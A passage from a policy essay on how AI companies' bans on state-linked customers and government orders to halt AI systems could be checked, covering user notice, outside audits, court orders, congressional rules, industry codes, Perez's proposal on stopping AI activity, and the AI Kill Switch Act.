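This justifies delaying notice but not abolishing it. Even the DSA requires providers to give reasons only by the time a restriction takes effect, and only if they have the customer's contact details. On the day of a ban, OpenAI could tell the user that the account had been used to plan a covert political campaign, without explaining how investigators found out. An innocent user, such as a researcher who studies propaganda, would then know enough to object.

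An outside auditor with access to the private records could check the bans afterwards. Suppose the auditor examined a random sample of 200 of a year's bans on state-linked users and found inadequate evidence in ten. The best estimate would be that 5 percent of the year's bans lacked adequate evidence, with a plausible range of roughly 2 to 9 percent. The auditor could publish that figure without exposing anyone. The auditor could also check whether "high confidence" attributions had better evidence than "low confidence" ones. The audit would still miss cases where convincing evidence pointed to the wrong person, so users would also need a way to appeal.

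Courts can also act without warning the target. In 2010 Microsoft obtained a US federal court order to disrupt Waledac, a network of hijacked computers, before the unnamed people running it knew about the case. A judge who hears only one side still provides an outside check on the company, though an imperfect one. Court approval would be far too slow for every banned account, but it makes more sense for large operations that also depend on other companies' systems.

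### Proposals for shared rules and outside review

Rozenshtein wants Congress to set the rules for military AI. It could specify which systems the military may buy, what companies must or must not build into them, and what the public gets to know about their use. He argues that only legislation survives a change of supplier or president, since a government that loses Anthropic can buy an unrestricted model elsewhere. O'Keefe (2026) proposes in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* that the executive branch get congressional approval before deploying advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse.

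These proposals would answer the complaint that neither a chief executive nor a defence secretary should settle such questions in a contract. A separate Lawfare analysis makes the same complaint about procurement in general, calling the present system "regulation by contract". But a Congress controlled by the president's party might approve whatever he asked for, and its rules would do little to protect people whom a foreign government monitors using American cloud services.

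Companies could instead agree on common rules. Perez describes a precedent from 2008, when security companies, internet registries and service providers worked together against the Conficker computer worm. One participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". A voluntary code for state customers would probably have the same weakness, because a company that ignored it could take the business the others gave up. A review board created by one company has the further problem that the company can reject its recommendations, as Meta could in the Oversight Board's Cambodia case.

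Perez's own proposal in *The Law of Stop* is more detailed. It concerns halting dangerous AI systems rather than cutting off customers, but much of it applies to both. He asks who may order a stop, what evidence justifies it, whose knowledge counts and what is technically possible. Of 40 AI governance instruments he examined, only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop or when a system may resume.

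Perez would let a public agency order cloud companies and other infrastructure providers to interrupt specified AI activity to prevent serious, imminent harm. Each order would:

- identify the activity and limit disruption to other users;
- state its reasons;
- expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary;
- say what would allow service to resume, and who could certify that;
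- be open to prompt review.

The conditions for resuming service are the most useful addition. After two crashes, American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX and later listed the repairs each aircraft needed before it could fly again. A ministry that loses a service could get a similar list of conditions, which would give it a reason to change its behaviour.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. It would also require companies to be able to suspend a particular account or pattern of use. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, the Secretary would have to answer within five days, and the company could seek review in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The order would stay in force during these steps. On that timetable,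 Anthropic would have had a formal answer by about 19 June, 11 days before the government lifted its controls. Perez points out that the bill sets no expiry date and no conditions for resuming service.

Court review may be a weaker check than it appears. Perez recounts how a court blocked a six-month ban on deepwater drilling that the government imposed after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. A rule that treats every foreigner as a potential hacker is open to the same objection. But after the drilling ruling, the government withdrew its ban and issued another to the same effect, and an appeals court found that this did not breach the injunction.

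Public emergency orders also don't fit a provider that wants to cut off its own government, because the agency would be judging a dispute involving its own side. The contract could instead name an independent arbitrator with clearance to see secret records. An arbitrator might have helped in the Paragon case, where Italy would not show its logs to a foreign company but did answer to a parliamentary committee. However, both sides would have to agree on the arbitrator before any dispute arose, and a government that can insist on "any lawful use" has little reason to accept one.
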